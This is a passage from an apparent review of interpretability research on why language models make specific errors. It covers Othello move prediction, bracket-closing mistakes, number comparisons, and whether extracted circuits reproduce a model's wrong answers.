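The network trained on random games holds up very well, but it may not have learned the whole board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, further trained networks that already predicted Othello moves to output the whole board. Mamba networks, an alternative to transformers, often predicted the wrong board, but it frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The researchers suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to find the legal moves.

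They tested this idea by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1, training the networks briefly on 100 labelled examples, and checking how the networks labelled other boards. A network that relied on the board state should give the same label to different move orders that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a transformer that had never been trained on Othello. It scored 0.63 at telling apart boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. The test covered only the first ten moves.

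The same study also produced contrary evidence. The researchers trained the networks to report which colour had more discs, which the set of legal moves doesn't reveal. The transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training, so it must have learned something about the board beyond which moves are legal. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) compared seven language models trained on Othello and also concluded that such models learn the layout of the board.

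These results are compatible if a network represents most of the board but is less accurate about discs that don't affect its next prediction. The linear probes described earlier classified 99.6% of squares correctly after layer 6, or about one error every four boards. The network's top-ranked move is illegal in only one of every 10,000 positions. Some of the errors may come from the probe itself, but the gap is so large that most of the network's errors about the board must not lead to illegal moves. A wrong colour can cause an illegal move only if the disc lies on a line that determines whether that move is legal.

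### Wrong boards and wrong choices

A network can make an illegal move because it represents the board incorrectly, or because it represents the board correctly but still picks an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity tried to separate these causes in chess. They played against their networks using legal moves chosen to make a probe misread the board as badly as possible. Whenever a network replied with an illegal move, they checked whether that move would have been legal on the board the probe read.

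In networks trained on the largest datasets, this was true of only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves, depending on the data and the training method, compared with 26% to 58% in networks trained on 500,000 games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board found by the probe has little influence on the chosen move.

Their evidence for that conclusion is limited because the probe read the board from the last layer, after which no component could use it. An earlier layer might have chosen the move from a wrong board that later layers corrected. In Othello, editing the network's representation of the board in earlier layers changes the predicted moves. Repeating the chess test on an Othello network, with probes at several layers, would show whether its illegal moves usually begin with a misread board.

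### Tracing an illegal move to its rules

"OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" (2024) suggested that the network's illegal moves might occur in rare cases that its learned rules handle badly. No published study appears to have traced an individual illegal move to particular rules, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

Removing rules shows only that the proposed mechanism is possible. Singh and colleagues ablated the neurons for one line of discs and counted an error whenever an illegal move outranked a legal one. In positions where that line made a move legal, the error rate rose from 0.004% to 0.6%. In positions where a different line made the move legal, it rose to only 0.3%. A missing rule can thus cause illegal predictions, but the undamaged network's errors may have other causes.

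A test of the conjecture about rare cases has to separate rarity from difficulty and account for the number of legal moves. If only one move is legal, an illegal move has to outscore just that one, but in another position it might have to outscore ten.

The board's symmetry offers a way around both problems. Othello's four opening moves are rotations or reflections of each other, so every game that begins with one has equally difficult counterparts that begin with the others. Li and colleagues trained a network on games that left out one of the openings, which makes it ideal for this test. If rarity causes errors, the network should make more of them in games with the missing opening than in their counterparts. Its overall error rate of 0.02% doesn't show whether it does.

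To identify the rules responsible, researchers would have to start with illegal moves that the network chose by itself. They could then use probes to check whether each move would be legal on the network's internal board. If so, the fault is probably in the early layers that work out colours. If not, it is more likely in the pattern neurons or in the last layer, which lowers the scores of some legal moves.

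Singh and colleagues' decision trees predicted neurons' activations about equally well from the true board and from the network's internal version of it. Comparing the two predictions at an illegal move could show whether a neuron deviated from its usual rule or applied it correctly to an inaccurate internal board.

Researchers would then need to ablate the suspected neurons and check that the model ranks a legal move first again. Ablating equally active neurons with different rules should not have the same effect. Researchers would also need to explain why the same misfire doesn't cause illegal moves on other boards, for instance by finding the rules that outweigh it there.

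Even then, it would be easy to find neurons that seem to explain an error after it happens, because the network has 16,384 neurons and almost any move will have some that favour it. Predicting errors would be much more convincing. Researchers could use the known rules to construct legal games in which several rules should misfire together in favour of the same illegal move. If the hypothesis is right, the network should choose that move far more often than it chooses illegal moves in equally rare positions where the rules work.

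## Bracket errors: when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones

When language models write code, they sometimes close the wrong number of brackets, a mistake about as easy to check as an illegal move in Othello. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that most of the models contain components that reliably favour the right number of brackets, and that errors occur when less reliable components outweigh them.

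Each prompt is an unfinished line of Python, preceded by a comment describing what the line should print. After `print(str(str(819`, for example, the model must write three closing brackets. All seven models have a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so they choose between these four tokens in one step. Prompts that need the same number of brackets differ only in the three-digit number.

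### Scoring each component as if it answered alone

Rai and colleagues measured how much each head and neuron directly adds to every logit at the last position. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it added more to the right bracket token's logit than to those of the other three bracket tokens. They called a component accurate for a given number of brackets if it was correct on at least 70% of the prompts that needed that number.

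All the models almost always closed one or two brackets correctly. The table shows their accuracy on the harder prompts and the number of accurate heads.

| Model | Accuracy, three brackets | Accuracy, four brackets | Heads in total | Heads accurate for one number only | Heads accurate for two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49% | 0% | 144 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 93% | 0% | 384 | 10 | 2 |
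| GPT-2 large | 88% | 0% | 720 | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 38 | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 1,024 | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 1,024 | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 1,024 | 23 | 4 |

Only 24 of the 5,520 heads were accurate for more than one number of brackets. Among roughly 550,000 neurons, 17 were accurate for two numbers and none for more. A neuron can't be accurate for more than two because it always adds a multiple of the same vector. It therefore ranks the four tokens in a fixed order, or in the reverse order when its activation is negative, so only the first and last tokens in that order can rank highest.

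A component can be accurate for one number of brackets without counting them. A head that always scores the three-bracket token highest is right on every three-bracket prompt and wrong on all others. The few heads that are accurate for several numbers are therefore much more informative than the many that are accurate for only one.

The best of them, head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b, was almost 100% accurate for all four numbers, while the whole model averaged 96%. The head attends mainly to the name of the first function whose bracket is still open. The comparison somewhat favors the head, because it is the best of 1,024 and only had to rank the right token above three others, whereas the model has to rank it above every other token in its vocabulary. Still, no fixed preference among the tokens could produce this score, so the head's output must depend on how many brackets are open.

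### Noisy promotion

Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b (L19N11) can help and interfere at the same time. When the prompt needs one bracket, its activation averages −1.04. The neuron's vector points away from the one-bracket token, so a negative activation raises that token's logit. When the prompt needs four brackets, the activation averages 1.29 and raises the four-bracket token's logit. But the vector also points towards the three-bracket token, so the neuron raises the logit of this wrong answer too. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion.

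To find out how common this is, Rai and colleagues counted a component as promoting a token if it gave that token at least half of the highest score it gave any token in the vocabulary. A component has high recall if it promotes a token in most of the cases where that token is right, and high precision if the tokens it promotes are mostly right. A few components had high recall, but none had high precision. They conclude that the models depend on many unselective components that raise the right token more than the wrong ones.

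A component with low precision can still be reliable, however. Suppose a component always adds 1 to the right token's logit and 0.8 to the logit of its strongest rival. It counts as promoting both tokens, yet it improves the right token's margin by 0.2. The four bracket tokens probably have similar unembedding vectors, which would make it hard to raise one logit without raising the others. The accuracy counts are better evidence of unreliability, because most of the components that favour the right token for one number of brackets often favour a wrong token for the other numbers.

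### Amplifying the reliable heads

If unreliable components outweigh reliable ones, strengthening the reliable ones should correct the errors. The researchers ranked components by how many bracket counts each was accurate for, and broke ties by F1 score. They then multiplied the outputs of the top-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2, which they chose for each model using separate prompts. This method, called RASteer, used the same components and factor for every prompt and token position, so it didn't require knowing the answer.

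Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% for all four bracket counts, except GPT-2 small on four brackets. Amplifying neurons helped much less. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying five heads was enough to fix the three-bracket prompts, while amplifying 60 neurons changed nothing.

Rai and colleagues can't explain why GPT-2 small is the exception. It has one head that is accurate for four brackets, but so does GPT-2 medium, where the method works, and the top 60 heads of the two models have similar F1 scores. If the balance between reliable and unreliable components decides the answer, it should differ between the models in a way that explains why only GPT-2 medium recovers, but the F1 scores don't show such a difference.

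They also tried ranking heads by activation patching, which includes a head's effects through later components. This worked about as well as RASteer in models with more than a billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. The comparison is slightly unfair on the four-bracket task, because patching requires prompts that the model gets right. The GPT-2 models got none right on that task, so their patching scores came only from easier prompts.

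Another experiment suggests why the patching method failed in small models. Amplifying RASteer's top ten heads in GPT-2 medium gave about 100% accuracy on four brackets. When the researchers also amplified five heads that patching had found at earlier token positions, accuracy fell to 4%. Those heads pass information to later components, which may not work properly when the signal is stronger than usual.

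Amplifying 20 heads had small side effects on other code. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, CodeLlama-7b solved one problem fewer, Pythia-6.9b one more and Llama2-7b nine more. With up to 60 heads amplified, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b lost between 1 and 1.5 percentage points.

The method was less effective in arithmetic, where Rai and colleagues amplified 30 heads ranked by recall.

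| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama3-8b | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

The largest gain was 20 percentage points, but the median was about 2. Arithmetic problems vary far more than the bracket prompts, and neurons seem to do most of the calculation, so amplifying a fixed set of heads may help less.

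### Outweighed or slightly biased

The jump from 0% to 100% is weaker evidence than it looks that good components were losing to bad ones, because a small change in the margin can produce it. Suppose the reliable heads contribute 2 to the margin on a four-bracket prompt and the rest of the model contributes −2.2. The margin is −0.2, and multiplying the reliable heads' contribution by 1.2 raises it to +0.2. Since the prompts differ only in a three-digit number, their margins are probably similar, so the same change can correct all of them.

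This works equally well whether the −2.2 comes from hundreds of misfiring rules or from a constant bias toward fewer brackets. A small bias would also explain why GPT-2 XL never closed three brackets correctly, while two smaller models of the same design did so about nine times out of ten. Rai and colleagues warn that using synthetic data may have made their method look more effective than it is.

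A simple test would be to add a constant to each bracket token's logit, using the same four constants on every prompt. If this also gave 100% accuracy, the models would already be distinguishing the four cases, and only their decision thresholds would be wrong. Reporting the margins before and after amplification would also help. A margin of −0.2 would suggest a slight bias, whereas −10 would mean that other components were strongly counteracting the reliable heads.

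Whether an intervention works can depend heavily on the margin. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) shows this with another one-token mistake, in which a model writes a plus or minus sign wrongly in a long calculation but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The researchers subtracted an internal direction that represents "minus" at a few late layers in five models. In Phi-4, where wrong signs in determinant calculations had a median lead of 17.8 logits, this changed only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs.

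In Llama-3.3-70B, the same intervention corrected 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in integration problems, but it also spoiled all 24 of the correct ones. It had made the model less likely to write a minus, whether or not a minus was right. Testing it only on the errors would have suggested that it had repaired the calculation. RASteer avoids this problem on its own prompts, because amplifying the same heads gives the right answer for all four numbers of brackets in most models.

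The bracket study also lacks a comparison with amplifying randomly chosen heads. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows why this matters. Wang and Veitch made the language model Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully by editing 16 heads that probes had linked to truthfulness. However, once they optimised the edits, random heads often worked just as well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were as effective as retraining the model more widely.

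Their optimised edits could write almost anything into the model, whereas RASteer can only strengthen what a head already writes. Success at random heads would therefore be more surprising in the bracket study. The patching-based ranking failed in small models, which also shows that amplifying relevant heads isn't always enough. But in Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads gave about 100% accuracy. Rai and colleagues take this to mean that the model has several useful mechanisms. It might also mean that many sets of heads can supply the small push the model needs.

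The bracket study would need to compare its reliable heads with many random sets to show that they are special, because results can vary widely from one random set to another. *Inherited Heads* (2026) tested five random sets of 29 heads in a model that processes speech. Every set had the same number of heads from a given layer, yet their steering accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 65%.

Another approach is to weaken the components that support wrong answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, did this for problems that take many written steps. Most of the additional errors in longer problems fell into a few recurring types, as one would expect if the same rules kept failing. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching off heads that favoured wrong answers raised average accuracy on seven tasks by 6.8 percentage points. With an oracle to locate the errors, accuracy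 rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. The oracle result is generous, since a method that acts only on errors can't make a right answer wrong.

The right answer often returned when the researchers removed a single head, which is more direct evidence of harmful components than the bracket study provides. But it doesn't show that separate groups of heads produce right and wrong answers. In one of the tasks, six of the ten heads that did most to write the answer were the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

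### One bracket counter, or many

Bracket errors can also arise without competition between components. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. One model had to close a flat list with one square bracket and a nested list with two. One of its attention heads averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head predicts two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

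In an invented example, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close too few brackets after a long nested list, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close too many. Both predictions were right, and ordinary models of similar ability also closed too few brackets after long lists.

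The averaging rule is a single heuristic, not a bag of them. It fails even when no other component opposes it, because its average is a poor substitute for a count. Adding irrelevant text before the brackets in Rai and colleagues' prompts would show whether their models have the same weakness. If accuracy fell steadily as the text grew longer, an averaging rule would explain the errors better than a constant bias would.

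Forcing weights to zero encourages a model to use small circuits, so ordinary models may use many more components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a model that closes an angle bracket after "< u , v" and explains this using 158 parts of the model's weight matrices, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and other delimiters.

Rai and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes contributions simply add up, and may miss components that suppress noise. Their scores could even classify a useful suppressor as faulty, because scoring a component in isolation doesn't show what it is responding to. Suppose earlier heads raise the three-bracket token too much and a later head lowers it. If the later head adds nothing to the correct four-bracket token and raises some unrelated token, it doesn't count as promoting the right answer, even though it improves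 the correct token's margin over the three-bracket one.

Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the models that Agarwal and colleagues studied, may contain such an arrangement. Its layers 75 and 78 push towards a minus sign even when the model correctly writes a plus. Layer 77 pushes hardest the other way when the model writes a plus. They conclude that the model makes errors when nothing counteracts its bias towards minus signs. If they are right, the model's accuracy depends partly on whether other components counteract that bias when the correct sign is a plus, which a ranking of components by average reliability would not capture.

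### Why 9.11 can seem larger than 9.8

In the bracket study, some components favour right answers and others favour wrong ones, but Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, reports a case where the same components produce both. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly says 9.8 is bigger than 9.11 when the question ends with "Answer:", but gets it wrong when the prompt labels the question "Q:" and the answer "A:".

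Sandoval copied the attention patterns of layer 10 from the successful format into the failing one, and the model gave the right answer. Copying them in the other direction caused the error. He reports that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads were enough to fix the error, that seven were not, and that odd-numbered heads never worked. At a coarse level, the circuits for the right and wrong answers shared all their main connections. Many of the same internal features were active in both cases but at different strengths, such as one with an activation of 15.1 in the failing format and 9.8 in the successful one.

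A simple sum could also produce the threshold of eight heads that Sandoval interprets as a switch between distinct modes of computation. If each copied head adds 0.25 to a margin that starts at −1.9, seven heads leave it at −0.15 and eight bring it to +0.1. The model always picks the token with the highest logit, so its answer changes abruptly even though the margin rises gradually.

The claim about even and odd heads is more doubtful. Heads within a layer work in parallel, and their numbering plays no role in the computation. The paper also reports in one place that single even-numbered heads succeed and in another that no single head does, and it is inconsistent about which prompt format fails.

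The evidence also comes from very few examples. Sandoval repeated the main tests 1,000 times, but the model always chose its top token, so the repetitions add almost no evidence. Only two of the five pairs of numbers produced the error in the failing format, and the repair worked for one of those two pairs (9.8 and 9.11). The paper nevertheless gives a success rate of 80%.

Both studies suggest that a model can fail even when it has the components needed to answer correctly, and that different subsets of heads can repair the error. Rai and colleagues attribute the error to faulty components, which they think have too much influence, whereas Sandoval thinks the prompt format changes how strongly shared components respond. These explanations may be closer than they seem, because noisy promotion also involves components that are active whether the answer is right or wrong. A circuit diagram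 that lists the same connections in both cases doesn't show whether their contributions to the margin have changed.

The error with 9.11 is probably narrow. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports that language models were 100% accurate when comparing numbers written in the same notation. When one number was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580, seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Probes still recovered the correct comparison from the models' activations more than 90% of the time.

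Two of these models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always chose the second number. Such a fixed preference can hide information the model has already computed, much as a small bias might hide a correct count of brackets. Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, but ordinary fine-tuning on such comparisons raised the seven models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%.

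## Whether circuit explanations reproduce a model's wrong answers

If a model's answer depends on the balance of many contributions, a circuit that keeps only the most helpful components should get some prompts right that the full model gets wrong. Such a circuit would explain the model's correct answers but not its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing circuits have this flaw in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*.

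### Correct agreement and error agreement

The researchers separate the prompts that the full model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives, and error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and a circuit gives the same answer on 985 of those. On the model's 10 errors, the circuit repeats the wrong answer twice and gives the right answer eight times. Its correct agreement is 99.5% and its error agreement is 20%. Overall it matches the model on 98.7% of prompts, even though it fails to reproduce most of the model's errors. It also looks slightly better than the model, because it answers 993 prompts correctly.

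Zhang and colleagues tested four circuits for the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had mapped one of them, with 26 heads, by hand. Three automatic methods produced the others. ACDC goes through the connections between components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from how sensitive the output is to it, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The researchers set all three methods to find circuits that match the full model's output probabilities, whether or not the model's answer was right.

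They also tested circuits in a small four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, choosing from 14 candidates. They replaced the values of components or connections outside the circuit with either averages or values from another prompt. The table shows some of the results.

| Task and circuit | Replacement values | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
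|---|---|---|---|
| Names, mapped by hand (26 heads) | Average | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Names, mapped by hand (26 heads) | Another prompt | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Names, ACDC (402 connections) | Average | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Names, Edge Pruning (about 260 connections) | Average | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Names, EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | Average | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Python, mapped by hand (8 heads) | Average | 77.1% | 35.8% |
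| Python, mapped by hand (8 heads) | Another prompt | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Python, EAP-IG (500 connections) | Average | 65.6% | 69.4% |

On the names task, the circuits with average replacements matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Since the task has only two possible answers, random guessing would match about half of the errors. The circuits must therefore leave out something that pushes the full model towards the wrong name. The EAP-IG circuit matched the most errors, but it keeps about a fifth of the model's connections.

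The gap between the two measures can shrink because a circuit reproduces more of the model's errors or because it reproduces fewer of its right answers. In the Python task, the hand-mapped circuit's gap shrank to 8 points with values from another prompt, mainly because the circuit no longer reproduced many of the right answers. The EAP-IG circuit matched more than two-thirds of the errors, whereas guessing among 14 names would match about 7%. It therefore contains much of what causes the errors, although it also misses about a third of the right answers.

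### Small margins, rare errors and biased outputs

When a model answers wrongly, its top choice tends to have only a small lead over the runner-up, so even a slight inaccuracy in the circuit could change the answer. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that had similar leads. On difficult science questions, the small leads explained why one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B matched errors less often than right answers. The circuit, which kept 2% of the connections, matched 54.9% of the errors and 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of the right answers with leads similar to those of the errors.

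The gap remained on the names task, where the hand-mapped circuit matched 94.9% of the comparable right answers and 14.8% of the errors. An influence missing from the circuit could produce this result. Suppose the circuit contributes +3 to the margin on two prompts, and the rest of the model contributes −2.8 on one and −3.2 on the other. The full model's margins are +0.2 and −0.2, so its two answers are equally fragile. The circuit alone has a margin of +3 on both prompts, so it answers both correctly and doesn't reproduce the model's error.

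Errors may also be too rare to influence the automatic methods, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 test prompts. However, one circuit in Gemma-2 2B was found using science questions, 38% of which the model got wrong. With 1% of the connections, that circuit still matched 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the errors.

The researchers also gave errors half of the total weight when they used ACDC to find a circuit for the names task. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on prompts the model got wrong, but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on prompts it got right. This is a poor trade because errors are so rare. Across the 100,000 test prompts, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more of the model's errors but about 7,600 fewer of its right answers.

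A circuit might also reproduce more errors because something makes it favour wrong answers in general. When Zhang and colleagues filled in the missing components with values from prompts that the model gets wrong, error agreement on the names task rose. However, adding a constant to the repeated name's logit raised agreement at least as much, while losing about as many right answers. The new values may therefore have contained nothing specific to each error.

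On science questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, adding a fixed offset for each answer letter to the circuit's logits raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. The circuit apparently had a bias toward certain letters that the full model lacked, and this caused some of their disagreements. Such a bias is much easier to fix than a missing rule.

### Restoring what the circuit leaves out

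Zhang and colleagues extended the hand-mapped circuit to find the missing influences in the names task. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each restoring one attention head's real output at one kind of position, such as the last word or the correct name. The search rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors and penalised extensions that were large or lost right answers. They selected 63 additions to the original 26 heads.

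On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, extending the circuit raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1%. Correct agreement fell by 0.41 percentage points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's wrong answers and 106 fewer of its right answers. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points.

A constant bias towards the repeated name that matched the extension's agreement on correct answers brought error agreement to only 20.4%. Random additions with a similar structure brought it to between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. The choice of heads and positions therefore matters a lot. But random additions typically doubled error agreement, which suggests that many parts of the model influence the errors somewhat.

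The extension also helped when the missing heads took values from other prompts instead of averages, raising error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%.

### Two routes to the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues then traced how the additions produced the 137 newly reproduced errors. One example begins "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital" and ends "Courtney gave a bone to". The full model ranks Courtney above Sara, while the original circuit correctly ranks Sara higher.

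The first route starts at the object word, here "bone". The S-inhibition heads send a signal that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Information about the object changes this signal, so the name movers attend more to Courtney and copy the wrong name. The researchers copied only this change in the signal into the original circuit's name movers, including the negative and backup ones. The circuit then chose the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases.

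They also replaced the information that the added heads took from the object word with what those heads would have taken from "snack", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the replacement but kept the S-inhibition heads' outputs unchanged, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. The object word therefore acts largely through subject inhibition, but in the remaining 39 cases, changing its effect on other parts of the circuit was enough to restore the right name.

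In the second route, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, which affects how strongly later heads attend to it. In an example where the right answer is Katie, a name mover attends less to Katie and so copies the name less strongly, while a negative name mover attends more to Katie and lowers Katie's logit further. Both changes favour Vanessa, the wrong answer.

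To test this route, the researchers changed only the information that the name movers use to find the correct name. This reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The same change at the repeated name, or at all remaining positions, reproduced none. The counts for the two routes add up to 155, so at least 18 of the 137 errors can arise through either route alone.

In an earlier study, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that object words affect how well the circuit matches the model. They compared the outputs of the hand-mapped circuit and GPT-2 small on a million combinations of prompts and replacement values. They found that the largest differences often involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. However, four of the ten worst cases involved a basketball. In all ten, the full model gave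 the right name, so the object's influence isn't always harmful.

### Recurring rules or disturbances

These results fit the idea that minor influences determine particular errors. In these sentences, the object shouldn't affect who receives it, and the model usually chooses the right name whatever the object is. But when the margin between the names is small, the object's influence can make the model choose the wrong one. The original circuit left out this influence, so it could not reproduce the resulting errors.

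The same results are weaker evidence that the influences are rules. One signal reproduced 120 of the 137 errors, but the S-inhibition heads are the main part of the circuit that steers the name movers, so almost any earlier disturbance might act through them. If "bone" triggers a heuristic, it should lower the right name's margin for most pairs of names. If its effect varies unpredictably between pairs, interference between unrelated signals would be a better explanation.

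The 120 errors also come from a selected group, because the researchers traced only errors that their extension had newly reproduced. They are 53% of all 225 errors in the test. The extended circuit still missed 56 errors, and their causes may be more varied.

The errors that Zhang and colleagues traced arise from the same heads that usually produce the right answer, so an account of those heads is incomplete if it omits inputs that can reverse their effect. A circuit explanation may not need to cover errors with a separate cause, just as a description of how a clock keeps time needn't explain why it stops when someone drops it. Zhang and colleagues regard agreement on errors as a necessary test of a circuit but not a sufficient one, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer as the model for a different reason.

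The detailed evidence comes from one circuit in a model with 124 million parameters, on a task with two allowed answers. The researchers left all the neurons active throughout the case study, so they couldn't tell from it which neurons contribute to the errors. They also measured agreement in larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, but did not trace errors in them. Larger models may have more or different routes to a wrong answer.

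### Whether a breakdown into rules is unique

Even a circuit that reproduces most errors may be only one of many that could. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined how much circuits for the same task can differ, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to recognise a repeated sequence of random words and predict the word that had followed it the first time.

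The researchers ran ACDC three times per model on each of five sets of words, four ranging from rare to common and one mixed. Across five models, this gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections found for a given set appeared in all three runs. Yet across the five models, circuits from different runs worked about equally well on each other's test data. Connections that ACDC found for only one set helped, on average, 81% to 97% as much with the other sets as with their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

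The differences between the circuits therefore seem to be mostly accidental results of the search. To check that they could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. The circuits for these two rules had little in common, and the parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

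However, circuits that succeed equally often may fail on different examples. In all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. Their average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, depending on the model. Two circuits with those accuracies would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The agreement is good evidence that the frequency of the words makes no difference, but it doesn't show that the circuits make the same mistakes.

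Chen, Jin and colleagues found even less overlap on the task with Mary and John in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). Two circuits in GPT-2 small both answered every prompt correctly but shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections they used between them. In 20 searches that penalised overlap with earlier circuits, only 11 connections appeared every time. The full model also answered all these prompts correctly, so there were no errors on which to compare the circuits.

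Chen and colleagues explain the result with a counting argument. A model has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones must have nearly the same total effect. This shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and their closeness to the full model is a separate assumption. If the model's top answer leads by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt, and a circuit changes every logit by less than $\gamma/2$, the circuit will give the same answers as the model, including the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues found low error agreement, which shows that circuits can be very good at a task without being that close to the model.

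Some differences between circuits have causes other than the search that found them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on different variants of the same task. The two circuits in a pair each worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. A model may therefore use different mechanisms for prompts that researchers treat as one task.

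The number of alternatives also seems to depend on the margin. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question often made the model give the simpler question's answer, which is Simba in this example. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question.

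In 28 cases, replacing all 12 neurons changed which of the two answers the model preferred. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each do this in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, errors with small margins will be especially hard to attribute to one set of components, because several sets could each change the answer.

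Finding the right components still wouldn't show which rules they follow. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One task was exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could be validly interpreted as several different sequences of logic gates. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" use different intermediate steps but always give the same result.

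*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and layers were similar across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example. A list of rules for individual neurons, like the one Nikankin and colleagues compiled for arithmetic, may therefore be one of several valid descriptions. Predicting the model's wrong answers to new problems would be a harder test of such a list than explaining its right ones, because descriptions that agree on the right answers can differ on the errors.
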